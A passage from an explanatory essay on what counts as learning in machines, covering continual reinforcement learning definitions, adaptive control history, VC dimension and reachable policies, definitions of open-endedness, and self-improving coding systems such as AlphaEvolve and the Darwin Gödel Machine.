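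The results differed widely between tasks that computer scientists would consider closely related. With the best prompt for each task, the models averaged 94 per cent on finding a pattern and 63 per cent on checking a path through a maze, although a simple machine with a fixed number of states can do either. The highest possible score was 95 per cent, because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled one case in twenty.

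Conventional learning programs sometimes did better than the language models. The best prompt averaged 80 per cent over the four models at deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros, while a small conventionally trained neural network reached 95 per cent. The best prompt reached 61 per cent at recognising reversed strings, compared with 72 per cent for a program that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. The language models did better at finding a pattern, with 94 per cent against 87. However, the conventional programs had 2,000 training examples and a prompt held at most 100, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing the weights.

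Accuracy also fell when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples. It fell more than three times as steeply with prompts that asked the model to reason step by step as with prompts that gave only examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but is not robust. The conventional programs also lost accuracy on unfamiliar cases in every task but one, so poor generalisation is not limited to systems with frozen weights. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and expects them to score higher but to remain uneven across tasks and sensitive to unfamiliar cases.

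## Whether the argument proves too much

The state-space argument applies to a bakery's forecast, a slot-machine player, a language model and even a doorbell. If every system is a fixed rule acting on a state, then calling a particular system a fixed rule gives no information about it. This objection, the triviality charge, is largely correct.

The problem is worse if the fixed rule can use a clock. Suppose someone records whether the heating in a house was on or off on each of seven days, without knowing what controlled it. A device with a day counter and a list of seven entries would have produced the same record by the fixed rule "follow the next entry", even if the occupants had actually decided by tossing a coin every morning. Every possible record is consistent with the claim that some fixed rule produced it, so we can't predict anything from that claim alone.

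The argument can still refute the view that learners follow no fixed rule, because it applies to every system. *A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that an adaptive system's way of solving problems does not follow an algorithm, because it changes over time, but that the designer still specifies algorithms for the system at a "meta-level". The state-space argument establishes that this meta-level exists, but it doesn't help identify which systems have an interesting level below it.

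### Every agent as a switcher

If "fixed rule" is an empty label, so is "learner", which is just as easy to apply to everything. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) proves that we can describe any agent as switching among other policies.

They call the set of policies a *basis*, and any non-empty set will do. A *learning rule* $\sigma$ picks one member of the basis for each history $h$. The basis *generates* an agent $\lambda$ in an environment if some learning rule reproduces the agent's behaviour at every history that can occur there:

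$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$

On the right-hand side, $\sigma(h)$ is the policy chosen at that point, and the second $(h)$ applies it to the history.

A basis with two members, "always on" and "always off", can generate the thermostat with a fixed set-point of 20 degrees. The learning rule picks "always on" when the latest reading is below 20 and "always off" otherwise, which reproduces the thermostat exactly. The thermostat now appears to be searching through two policies and switching between them several times a day, though hardly anyone would call it a learner.

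According to the theorem, every agent in every environment has infinitely many bases that generate it without containing it. The proof is elementary. A thermostat that acts once a day, for example, can be generated from two faulty copies. One does what the thermostat would do on even days and the opposite on odd days, and the other is faulty on even days instead. Neither copy is the thermostat, but a rule that switches between them every midnight behaves exactly like it. Three copies, each right on a different day of a three-day cycle, form another basis, four form another, and so on. The general proof numbers every possible history and uses those numbers in place of days.

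The faulty copies are no simpler than the thermostat, and to build them we must already know what the thermostat does. So the theorem is not evidence that anything inside an agent is searching. Abel and his co-authors claim only that the agent acts *as if* it were, and they compare their use of the phrase with Milton Friedman's in economics. The state-space argument redescribes every learner as a fixed rule, and the theorem does the reverse.

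### Learners that never settle

A second definition separates agents that stop switching from those that keep switching. An agent *reaches* a basis if, after some possible history, it acts like a single member of the basis forever, whatever happens next. An agent is a *continual learning agent* relative to a basis if the basis generates it and it never reaches that basis.

The two thermostats from the beginning show how much the words "relative to a basis" matter. One has a fixed set-point, and the other moves its set-point by a quarter of each correction. The comparison assumes that the room keeps warming and cooling across the relevant temperatures and that the occupants may always make another correction.

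| Basis | Fixed set-point | Adjusting set-point |
|---|---|---|
| "Always on" and "always off" | never settles | never settles |
| "On below $T$", for every temperature $T$ | settled from the start | never settles |
| "On below 20 plus $c$ times the sum of corrections", for every number $c$ | settled from the start ($c = 0$) | settled from the start ($c = 1/4$) |

Both devices are continual learners under the first basis, and neither is under the last. Only the middle basis separates them the way most people would. The classification also depends on the environment. If the occupants move out and nobody can touch the dial again, the adjusting thermostat settles on a single threshold and stops being a continual learner, although nothing inside it has changed.

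Abel and his co-authors apply the definition to problems as well as agents. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners relative to the chosen basis. They prove that this status can disappear with a change of basis. It is enough to add the best agents to the basis, since an agent that belongs to a basis has already reached it. (The proof requires at least one available agent that is neither among the best nor in the original basis.)

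Even with an agreed basis, no general procedure can decide whether that basis generates a given agent. Suppose the environment displays the steps of a computer program, and the agent waits while the program runs and presses a button if it halts. A basis that contains only "always wait" generates this agent if and only if the program never halts, and Turing showed that no general method can determine whether a program halts. Whether an agent reaches a basis is also undecidable, but we can settle it for thermostats and most engineered devices by reading the design.

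Given a sensible basis, the definition can separate agents that keep switching policies from agents that settle. Abel and his co-authors tested two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each position and corrects the estimate slightly after every move. The agents moved around a grid that had a one in a thousand chance at each step of switching, without notice, among ten layouts, each with its own best policy. One version always corrected its estimates by a tenth of the error, and the other let that fraction shrink to zero. The basis consisted of the policies that a fixed table of estimates can produce, with a set amount of random exploration. Relative to this basis, the first version never stops switching and the second settles. Over 250 runs the first earned more reward, which the paper calls unsurprising. A bakery that let its smoothing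 weight shrink to zero would likewise stop responding to changes in demand.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, build a practical argument on this definition. They object to the usual practice of training a reinforcement learning system, freezing it and deploying it. If the system still receives a reward signal after deployment, and if no policy it can represent and find in practice is optimal, then the best agent for the job never settles on a fixed policy, and the developers have a continual learning problem even if they don't treat it as one. They give a checkers program that has provably solved the game as an example of a system with nothing left to gain.

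The smallest example Behdin and colleagues give is a network with 64 adjustable numbers, whose possible settings form the basis. Ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate that shrinks to zero ends at one setting, so it is not a continual learner. IDBD, a method that adjusts the learning rate from experience, keeps it above zero and is a continual learner. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that changing either the set of policies or the learning rule can reverse such a classification.

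Two further choices affect it. The first is how little an agent's policy must vary for the agent to count as "settled". They allow a definition under which an agent has stopped searching if it stays sufficiently close to one policy. Suppose a bakery's daily sales always fall between 80 and 120 loaves. Its smoothed forecast will end up in the same range and keep moving within it indefinitely. The forecaster has settled on 100 if the tolerance is 25 loaves, but it will never settle if the tolerance is one loaf.

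The other choice is where to draw the system's boundary. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as continual learning when the system triggers it itself, but point out that engineers usually decide when to retrain. One of their success stories is Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to software developers. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and its makers release a newly trained version every one and a half to two hours. The updated system showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Cursor Tab never settles if the system includes the company's release process, but if the system is only the model running between two releases, it is a fixed policy that somebody keeps replacing.

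In the same paper, Behdin and colleagues say that in-context learning can in principle count as a continual learning rule, because the context acts as part of the state. They consider it an open question whether a limited context is enough for the exploration a long deployment requires.

### The same difficulty in control engineering

Control engineers had this dispute in the 1950s and 1960s, about the word "adaptive". Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace its engineering use to a 1957 paper by Drenick and Shahbender, who took the word from biology and applied it to a controller that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Many other definitions soon followed, and engineers disagreed about what had to adapt, to what, how fast and from whose point of view.

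The 1957 definition implies that a non-adaptive controller is one whose parameters stay fixed, but whether a quantity is a parameter depends on how the system is described. Lotfi Zadeh, who later became known for fuzzy logic, gave a definition that doesn't use parameters in *On the definition of adaptivity* (1963). He called a system adaptive with respect to a family of conditions and a standard of performance if it meets the standard under every condition in the family. This makes explicit that adaptivity is relative, but it doesn't require the system to learn. Even a thick-walled house without a thermostat is adaptive with respect to the local weather and a standard of 15 to 25 degrees if it stays within that range in any of that weather.

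Brian Gaines examined both kinds of definition in 1969 in "Adaptive Control Theory," an entry in the *Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control*. He described an adaptive controller as a device with a lower level that acts by some policy and an upper level that selects the policy from an allowed set. More than fifty years before the theorem, he described the idea of a basis when he noted that this definition is partly arbitrary, because one policy is often a class of simpler policies.

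One of his examples is the relay controller, an ordinary piece of equipment that pushes with full force against any error, large or small. If the force is 10, the relay acts like a proportional controller with a gain of 5 at an error of 2, and like one with a gain of 2 at an error of 5. Engineers who thought in terms of proportional controllers classified it as "passively adaptive" because it seemed to choose a new gain for each error. The same controller selects nothing if the allowed set includes relays.

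Even a plain servo, a motor that turns until its position matches a command, counts as adaptive if the allowed policies are those with a constant output voltage. As the error shrinks, the servo moves from one such policy to the next. Gaines insisted that this example was not trivial, because the way a servo approaches its target is a good approximation to the behaviour of many adaptive loops. He accepted that every controller is in some sense adaptive. He also thought the arbitrary choice of allowed policies was useful to designers, who can treat today's adaptive controller as a single policy and build a new selector on top of it.

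Nearly two decades later, Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Feedback Control*, still found no definition that would let an engineer inspect a controller and decide whether it was adaptive. As a working description, he called adaptive control a kind of nonlinear feedback in which some states change quickly and others, which engineers call parameters, change slowly.

### Separating fast quantities from slow ones

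Åström's description suggests a way to keep the distinction between acting and learning. The adjusting thermostat's set-point, for instance, stays constant over an evening and changes over a winter. Many systems have no such structure, so saying that a system has it is informative.

It also makes the mathematics easier. If the adaptation is much slower than the machine, an engineer can replace the fast signals with their averages and get an equation for the parameters alone, as Åström does in *Adaptive Control – A Way to Deal with Uncertainty*. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) split an adaptive system into a fast subsystem and a slow one to find out when slow adaptation is stable.

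But a designer cannot always ensure that the parameters are slow. In a common type of adaptive controller, a parameter $\theta$ changes at the rate

$\dfrac{d\theta}{dt} = -k\,\varphi\, e$

where $e$ is the error, $\varphi$ is a signal such as the measured output, and $k$ is a small constant chosen by the designer. With $k = 0.01$ and both signals equal to 1, the parameter changes by 0.01 per second. If both signals grow to 10, it changes a hundred times as fast. Since the signals in turn depend on the parameter, Åström warns that a small $k$ does not easily guarantee slow change.

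Speed is also a poor guide to learning. Limescale builds up in a boiler over years, depends on how people have used it, and changes how the boiler heats the house, but the boiler has not learned anything. The dual controller, which acts on its current beliefs about a machine, has no separate class of slow parameters, yet engineers regard it as the ideal adaptive controller. A test based on time scales would therefore count the boiler as more of a learner than the controller.

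### Switching the learning off

A more practical test is to disconnect part of the system and see whether the rest still does its job. Åström describes an industrial controller built for this, the auto-tuner, which has a two-position switch.

In the tuning position, a relay pushes the process's output up whenever it is too low and down whenever it is too high. For many processes this produces a steady oscillation. If the relay pushes with strength $d$ and the output swings by $a$ to either side, the gain of the process at that frequency is about $\pi a/(4d)$. With $d = 1$ and $a = 0.2$ this is 0.16, so a proportional controller with a gain of about 6.4 would make the loop oscillate. A standard recipe then gives suitable settings for an ordinary controller. In the switch's other position, the ordinary controller runs with those settings and the tuning apparatus does nothing. Engineers sometimes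 use fully adaptive controllers the same way, letting them run until they perform well and then disconnecting the adaptation loop.

Here a physical switch separates learning from acting. Someone can flip it and compare the results, which don't depend on the words we use to describe them. Freezing the weights is the equivalent in a neural network.

Still, some parts of a system can be separated from the rest even though the system didn't learn them. An engineer can freeze the Kalman filter's gain on the third day, and the filter will keep forecasting, though less well. The gain follows a fixed schedule, so the filter never learned it from sales.

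Other systems can still learn after engineers freeze every part they thought to freeze. PlanTran, the network that learns to imitate a one-weight neuron, already has fixed weights. To stop it learning, an engineer would have to know which loop of signals carries the learned value, and break it. A successful freeze therefore shows where one piece of learning was stored, but it can't show that the parts still running do no learning.

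There are also systems that must keep learning to do their job. If an engineer had frozen the dual controller's estimate in Åström's simulation just before the machine's response changed sign, the controller would have pushed the output away from its target from then on. An operator would probably call the controller broken rather than say it had stopped learning.

### Choosing the basis for a purpose

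The remaining option is to accept that learning is relative to a basis and to let the purpose determine the basis. For Gaines, adaptivity is a relation among the controller, the system it controls and the controller's purpose. Once people have agreed on the point of view, they can use definite procedures to determine how adaptive the controller is. In the table of thermostats, if the purpose is to find a temperature that suits the occupants, the natural alternatives are temperatures, which selects the middle row.

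Abel and his co-authors defend their definition against the triviality charge in a similar way. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning must rest on some arbitrary point of reference, but add that in practice the choice is tightly constrained. A designer who chooses a neural network's architecture also chooses a basis, which is the set of all possible settings of its weights, and memory and computing power limit the network's size. The designer also picks a particular learning rule, such as gradient descent, whereas nobody builds a thermostat by alternating between two faulty ones.

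The defence works for the designer of a training run, but less well for a language model in use, because different people's purposes call for different bases. If the basis is the set of all weight settings, a model with frozen weights always stays at the same setting, so it counts as settled. A user who teaches the same model a new labelling scheme in a prompt is interested in the set of possible labelling schemes, and sees the model move from one scheme to another.

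People may also not notice that they have chosen a basis. Gaines thought that much of the early controversy about the word "adaptive" arose this way. Engineers classified policies differently, each thinking their own classification obvious, and they blamed the definition of "adaptive" for the disagreement.

This reply still holds up best of the three, because we can repair its weakness by stating the basis. "This system learns" is then an incomplete statement, like "this town lies to the north", and it becomes true or false once the speaker says what it is relative to. Time scales and switches remain useful as reasons for preferring one basis to another.

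### What one remembered number can do

If the labels depend on the description, it may seem that nothing real separates a controller that remembers from one that doesn't. A small example shows otherwise. A controller has to bring a position $x$ to zero with pushes $u$:

$x' = x + bu$

The effect $b$ is either 1 or −1, and the controller does not know which. The steering may have been connected backwards.

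Suppose the controller always pushes in proportion to the position, $u = -kx$. Then $x' = (1 - bk)x$, which shrinks towards zero only if $1 - bk$ lies between −1 and 1. This requires $k$ to be between 0 and 2 for $b = 1$, and between −2 and 0 for $b = -1$, so no constant $k$ works for both.

A controller with a memory solves the problem in two moves. It starts with the estimate $b = 1$ and pushes by $-x$. Then it divides the change in position by the push to get the true $b$, stores the result, and pushes by $-x/b$ from then on. If $b$ is −1 and the position starts at 4, the first push of −4 moves the position to 8. The change of 4 divided by −4 gives $b = -1$, and the next push, 8, brings the position to zero. The controller repeats the measurement after every push, so it would also detect a change in $b$ if the steering were rewired.

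This does not yet prove that the controller needs a memory, because the position can serve as one. For example, a rule could push by $-x$ when the size of $x$ is between 1 and 2, by $+x$ when it is between 2 and 4, by $-x$ when it is between 4 and 8, and so on, switching direction at each doubling. A push in the wrong direction doubles $x$, which moves it into the next band, where the rule pushes the other way. The position therefore reaches zero in at most two moves for either value of $b$, without the controller storing anything.

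The two controllers behave differently when the situation recurs. In the table, $b$ is −1, and somebody resets the position to 4 after each run.

| Controller | First run from 4 | Second run from 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gain, $k = 1$ | 8, 16, 32, … | 8, 16, 32, … |
| Measures and stores $b$ | 8, 0 | 0 |
| Alternating bands, no memory | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |

The controller that stores $b$ makes the mistake only once, while the one with the bands repeats it every time because returning the position to 4 erases the only record of what happened.

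Gaines's definition captures this difference. He suggests calling a controller "really adaptive" to a task if it eventually performs the task satisfactorily every time but did not do so from the start. This excludes controllers that merely happen to be good at everything. He also mentions a 1959 proposal for a crucial test of learning, which sets two tasks that no controller could be ready for at once. Reaching zero from 4 in a single move gives such a pair, because the right push is −4 when $b = 1$ and +4 when $b = -1$, and a controller with no observations yet cannot distinguish the two cases. The controller that stores $b$ fails at most once after each change of wiring. The one with the bands always succeeds when $b$ is 1 and always fails when $b$ is −1, however long it runs.

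In continuous time the trick with the bands is impossible. Åström's example is an integrator whose sign is unknown. Its output $y$ changes at the rate $bu$, so it cannot jump from one band to the next. To get from 4 to zero, it has to pass through every value in between. At those values the push $u$ must be negative if $b$ is 1 and positive if $b$ is −1. A push that depends only on the present $y$ cannot be both, so the controller needs some further internal state.

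One extra number is enough. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum published the rule

$u = y\,\theta^2 \cos\theta, \qquad \dfrac{d\theta}{dt} = y^2$

Since $y^2$ is never negative, $\theta$ never decreases, and it grows whenever the output is nonzero. As $\theta$ grows, the gain $\theta^2\cos\theta$ swings between positive and negative values of increasing size, about 39 at $\theta = 2\pi$, −89 at $3\pi$ and 158 at $4\pi$. Eventually the gain has the right sign and is large enough to drive the output to zero, and $\theta$ stops growing. The rule never estimates $b$. In Åström's simulation it starts with the wrong sign and recovers, though he chose the starting values carefully and warns that the rule can produce violent control actions.

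Extra state does not always bring such an advantage. The standard proofs that adaptive controllers are stable assume, among other things, that the designer knows the sign of $b$ and the time delay of the process. Åström points out that with this knowledge a designer could equally well use a high constant gain without adaptation.

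## How large and how open the set of reachable policies is

A controller that stores one number can recover from steering connected backwards, and a thermostat that stores one number can adapt to its occupants. Neither will ever play chess, because no value of its stored number would make it do so. This suggests comparing systems by the policies that experience can lead them to follow, even where people disagree about which systems learn.

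### Defining the set

Let $\pi_z$ be the mapping from the next input to the output while a system's enlarged state is $z$. The reachable policies are

$R = \{\pi_z : \text{some possible sequence of inputs leads from the starting state to } z\}$

The set of reachable policies depends on what counts as an input, what counts as an output, and which sequences of inputs are possible. If the input were the whole history, as in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, every system would have exactly one policy and there would be nothing to compare. So the input has to be shorter, such as one day's reading.

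For the adjusting thermostat, the input is the reading and the experience is the occupants' corrections. Its set-point has 81 possible values between 10 and 30 degrees. If the sensor reads in tenths of a degree, each value gives a different policy, so $R$ has 81 members. If it reads in whole degrees, the set-points 20.25, 20.5, 20.75 and 21 all switch the heating on at 20 and off at 21, and similar overlaps elsewhere leave $R$ with only 21 members. If the sensor reads in tenths but the dial moves only in steps of two degrees, the set-point moves in half-degree steps, and only 41 of the 81 policies can occur.

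Machine learning has names for the 81 and the 41. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) define a model's representational capacity as everything it can express under some setting of its parameters, and its effective capacity as only what a given training procedure can reach on some dataset. The set $R$ extends effective capacity to systems that keep learning while in use.

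### From a single number to whole programs

After a day's sales of $y$, the bakery's smoother forecasts $\tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{3}y$ for the next day. Its reachable policies are parallel lines. Experience can move the line up or down by changing $s$, but one more loaf sold always adds a third of a loaf to the next forecast.

A fixed linear filter might forecast sales as a weighted sum of the last seven days' figures. It uses more information than the smoother and may forecast much better. But if the seven figures together count as the input, its $R$ has a single member, because nothing that happens in the shop changes the weights. A program that adjusted the weights could reach a seven-dimensional family of policies.

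With ten slot machines, the bandit algorithm UCB1 has ten reachable policies, one for each machine, and its designer listed them all in advance. On a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, a table of action values selects one move for each square, which allows $4^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{60}$. These are all the possible mappings from squares to moves, and Q-learning can reach any of them with suitable rewards.

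A table with a row for every possible input is impractical for pictures, because there are $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. A neural network's weights determine an answer for every one of these images, including those it has never been given. Changing one weight usually changes the answers to many images at once.

A search over programs also drops the fixed form. Its candidates are texts in a programming language, and a few lines of code can handle inputs of any length, for example to check whether a string contains an even number of zeros. Given enough memory, a general-purpose language can express every mapping that any computer can compute. Counting texts doesn't give the number of policies, because different programs can compute the same mapping and no general method can always detect when they do.

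### Why counting parameters fails

The number of adjustable parameters is not a reliable measure of the size of $R$. One counterexample is a rule that labels a number $x$ as plus or minus according to the sign of $\sin(ax)$, where learning changes only $a$.

Take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose their labels should be minus, plus and minus. The value $a = 1011\pi$ works:

| Point $x$ | $ax$ | Sign of the sine |
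|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $101.1\pi$ | − |
| 0.01 | $10.11\pi$ | + |
| 0.001 | $1.011\pi$ | − |

The sine is positive just above an even multiple of $\pi$ and negative just above an odd one. The digits of 1011 therefore store the labels, with 1 for minus and 0 for plus, read from right to left, skipping the final 1. A fourth point at 0.0001 needs one more digit. Adding digits lets the rule fit any labelling of any number of such points, so a single parameter with unlimited precision can store any number of labels.

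A system with many parameters can also have a small set of reachable policies. A thermostat that stores a thousand numbers and uses their sum as its set-point still has only one threshold.

Neural networks lie between these extremes. According to *Memorization Capacity of Neural Networks with Conditional Computation* (2023), early results required a network to have about as many weights as examples to memorise them. Later work reduced this to roughly the square root of the number of examples for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, such a network needs about a thousand weights to memorise a million examples.

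### Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed a measure that depends on what the policies do rather than on their parameters. A set of policies with two possible outputs *shatters* a group of inputs if, for every way of assigning outputs to those inputs, the set contains a policy that produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the set shatters.

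The thermostat can shatter one reading, since some set-points turn the heating on at 20 degrees and others turn it off. It cannot shatter two readings, because no set-point turns the heating off at 18 and on at 22. Its VC dimension is therefore 1, even if the set-point can take infinitely many values. If the thermostat learned both a lower and an upper limit and heated only between them, the dimension would be 2. A table that stores one of two possible moves for each of 100 squares has dimension 100, and the sine rule has infinite dimension.

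The dimension also limits how many different labellings a set can produce. *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) treats all rules that agree on the given inputs as one "effective hypothesis", so $n$ inputs allow at most $2^n$ of them. For a set with VC dimension $d$, the limit is

$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$

A sensor with 401 possible readings allows about $5 \times 10^{120}$ on/off policies, but a set of dimension 1 can contain at most 402 of them.

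A finite VC dimension guarantees that, with enough random examples, a rule's error on those examples is a reliable guide to its error on new cases from the same source. The sine rule has no such guarantee because it can fit any labels on well-chosen points.

The points must be well chosen. For the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, no value of $a$ gives the labels plus, plus, minus, plus, because the first three labels force $a$ to lie between $\pi/3$ and $\pi/2$ (up to multiples of $2\pi$), where $\sin 4a$ is negative. VC dimension requires only that some group of points of a given size can be labelled in every possible way. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018) studies memorization capacity, a stricter measure that requires a network to fit every labelling of every group of that size. Memorization capacity is never larger than the VC dimension, and for the sine rule it is below four.

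VC dimension leaves out the training procedure. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) makes this criticism of classical complexity measures generally and adds that even effective capacity includes policies that are possible but very unlikely. It proposes counting only the policies that training produces with at least a chosen probability.

Experiments with random data show why it matters which policies training is likely to reach. Earlier work found that neural networks can fit pure noise without much longer training, so their effective capacity is enormous. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single pass through a set of handwritten digits, starting from 100 random initialisations. The network classified many real digits correctly every time and others wrongly every time, which suggests that it was picking up shared patterns. With noise, the images differed much less in difficulty.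 Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and that measures of capacity that ignore the data are unlikely to explain how well networks generalise.

VC dimension also doesn't depend on what the outputs are connected to. A one-threshold rule has a VC dimension of 1 whether it switches a lamp or a gas valve. A system's VC dimension doesn't indicate whether the system will keep producing anything new, which is a separate question from how many policies it has.

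### Large and open-ended

The table for the grid can reach $10^{60}$ policies, but anyone who understands the table knows the form of all of them. Open-endedness depends on whether a system's products continue to surprise observers.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of things and tries to predict the later ones. The things, which they call artifacts, can be designs, programs or successive versions of a policy. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's average error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

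- Novelty: for every $t$ and every $T > t$, there is a later $T'$ with $\ell(t, T') > \ell(t, T)$.
- Learnability: $\ell(t', T) < \ell(t, T)$ whenever $t < t' < T$.

In other words, some later item in the sequence is always harder to predict, and seeing more of the sequence always makes prediction easier. The paper's example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new in them, but a human engineering student finds them novel and learnable.

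A system with a very large set of possible tasks can still stop producing new abilities. The game-playing agent AdA trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, yet its new abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of one month. They argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset, but add that this argument might not hold if the model is retrained on new data or given new material in its context.

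Artificial-life research, which tries to reproduce features of living things in computers, has produced definitions of open-ended evolution that don't depend on an observer. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that an isolated finite deterministic system must eventually repeat itself. A row of three cells, each holding 0 or 1, has eight states, so in isolation it repeats within eight steps. For part of a larger system, open-ended evolution requires both *unbounded evolution* and *innovation*. The part shows unbounded evolution if it goes longer without repeating than it could in isolation, and innovation if no isolated system of the same kind, under any one fixed rule, could produce its sequence of states.

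They tested this on elementary cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and an automaton's rule could change as it ran. When the rule depended only on the state of a neighbouring automaton, 42 per cent of the three-cell automata met both criteria, compared with 0.7 per cent of the seven-cell ones. With random rule changes, the share fell from 7 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent. When the rule also depended on the automaton's own state, the share held up better, at 5 per cent for seven-cell automata with an environment two and a half times as wide.

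The state-space argument weakens this result. A three-cell automaton that also stores which of the 256 rules it is using has 2,048 states, not eight, so a run of more than eight steps without repetition is not very surprising. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that fewer automata might count as innovative if the comparison included a wider range of fixed rules.

### Three test cases

A generator of independent random numbers doesn't meet the definition by Hughes and colleagues, because once the observer knows how often each number comes up, the error stays the same. They say the same of a television showing static, and add that switching it between unrelated random channels makes it novel but not learnable. A generator that runs from a stored seed also fails the rival definition, because in isolation it eventually repeats. But a device whose rule changes with outside noise can pass, as some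 of the randomly changing automata did.

The smoother meets both conditions for open-endedness, although nobody would call it open-ended. Suppose the bakery's sales vary around a constant level by about 24 loaves, and an observer knows the smoothing formula but sees only the forecasts. The observer's typical error in predicting the forecast is 8.2 loaves one day ahead, 9.8 two days ahead and 10.5 three days ahead, and it keeps rising towards 11 without reaching it. For any given day, the error shrinks as the day approaches.

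An obvious fix is to require the error to grow without limit. That excludes this smoother, but not a number that drifts at random, such as the bakery's underlying demand when it has no upper bound. The squared error in predicting such a number grows in proportion to the number of days ahead. An observer who predicts the daily change instead of the level finds only noise and has nothing to learn. Hughes and colleagues let the observer's choice of error measure represent what the observer finds interesting, and here that choice alone determines whether the drifting number qualifies.

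The rival definition has a similar problem. In the earlier example, the smoother's forecasts were 90, 100, 100 and 110. No isolated device whose only state is the forecast could produce this sequence, because 100 leads once to 100 and once to 110. The forecasts therefore meet the definition of innovative, and if sales are varied enough, they can also run longer without repeating than the output of any isolated device with the same number of states. Adams and colleagues want to exclude systems whose rule never changes, but we can describe each day's sales either as an input to one fixed rule or as selecting a new rule for the forecast.

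An evolving population of programs easily meets the criteria of Adams and colleagues if outside scores and random choices keep influencing it. To apply the definition by Hughes and colleagues, someone would have to show programmers the early programs, ask them to predict features of later ones, and check whether seeing more examples improved their predictions, because a rising test score doesn't measure how predictable the later programs are.

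Researchers have not agreed on a definition since. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks*, report that some accept continual novelty as sufficient while others require growing complexity. They propose a narrower measure that is zero both for a system that settles into one pattern and for pure noise, and rises when a system keeps entering different lasting patterns. It would correctly be zero for the random generator and for a smoother with constant sales. But their version fixes the list of variables in advance, so it can't detect new kinds of variables, which a program that rewrites programs can add at any time.

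### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, improves a program by repeated variation and selection. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a person supplies instructions, an initial piece of code and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve draws programs from a database, has language models propose changes, compiles and scores the results, and returns only the best correct programs to the database. Its selection methods keep the database varied so it doesn't fill up with near-copies of the best program so far.

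During a run, the code changes but the evaluator and the selection procedure stay the same. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator, which the user typically provides, as the counterpart of fitness in natural selection. A program that scores badly will probably disappear, even if it does something remarkable. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that best guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If we count those experts as part of the system, its goals change too.

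AlphaEvolve's applications include data-centre scheduling and circuit design, as *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) notes. Tests of such systems usually measure how well the best program performs a chosen task. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports that an open-source system of the same type matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Such scores are evidence that the search finds good programs, but they don't measure how wide a range of programs it could reach.

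The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the method to the program that writes the code. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, it chooses a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting offspring joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

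After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second benchmark, Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues note that the SWE-bench problems were probably in the language models' training data. That alone can't explain the improvement, because the first and last agents used the same model. The machine also outperformed a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and another that always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive.

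The agents' Python code changed, gaining better editing tools and a way for agents to review proposed solutions, among other additions. The language models' weights, the way the archive was maintained and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues point out that Python can express any computable process, so the machine could potentially build any computable machine. This claim is about what the code can represent. The run produced 80 new agents, and how far a longer run would get depends on the frozen models and the benchmark as well as on Python.

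Later systems make more of the process changeable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by a measure of its whole line of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications, which the paper calls "fully open-ended". Here that means the procedure is editable, which doesn't guarantee that an observer will keep finding the results both novel and learnable. As with other self-rewriting code, a fixed interpreter still runs whatever the agent writes.

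### Finite machines, lookup tables and observers

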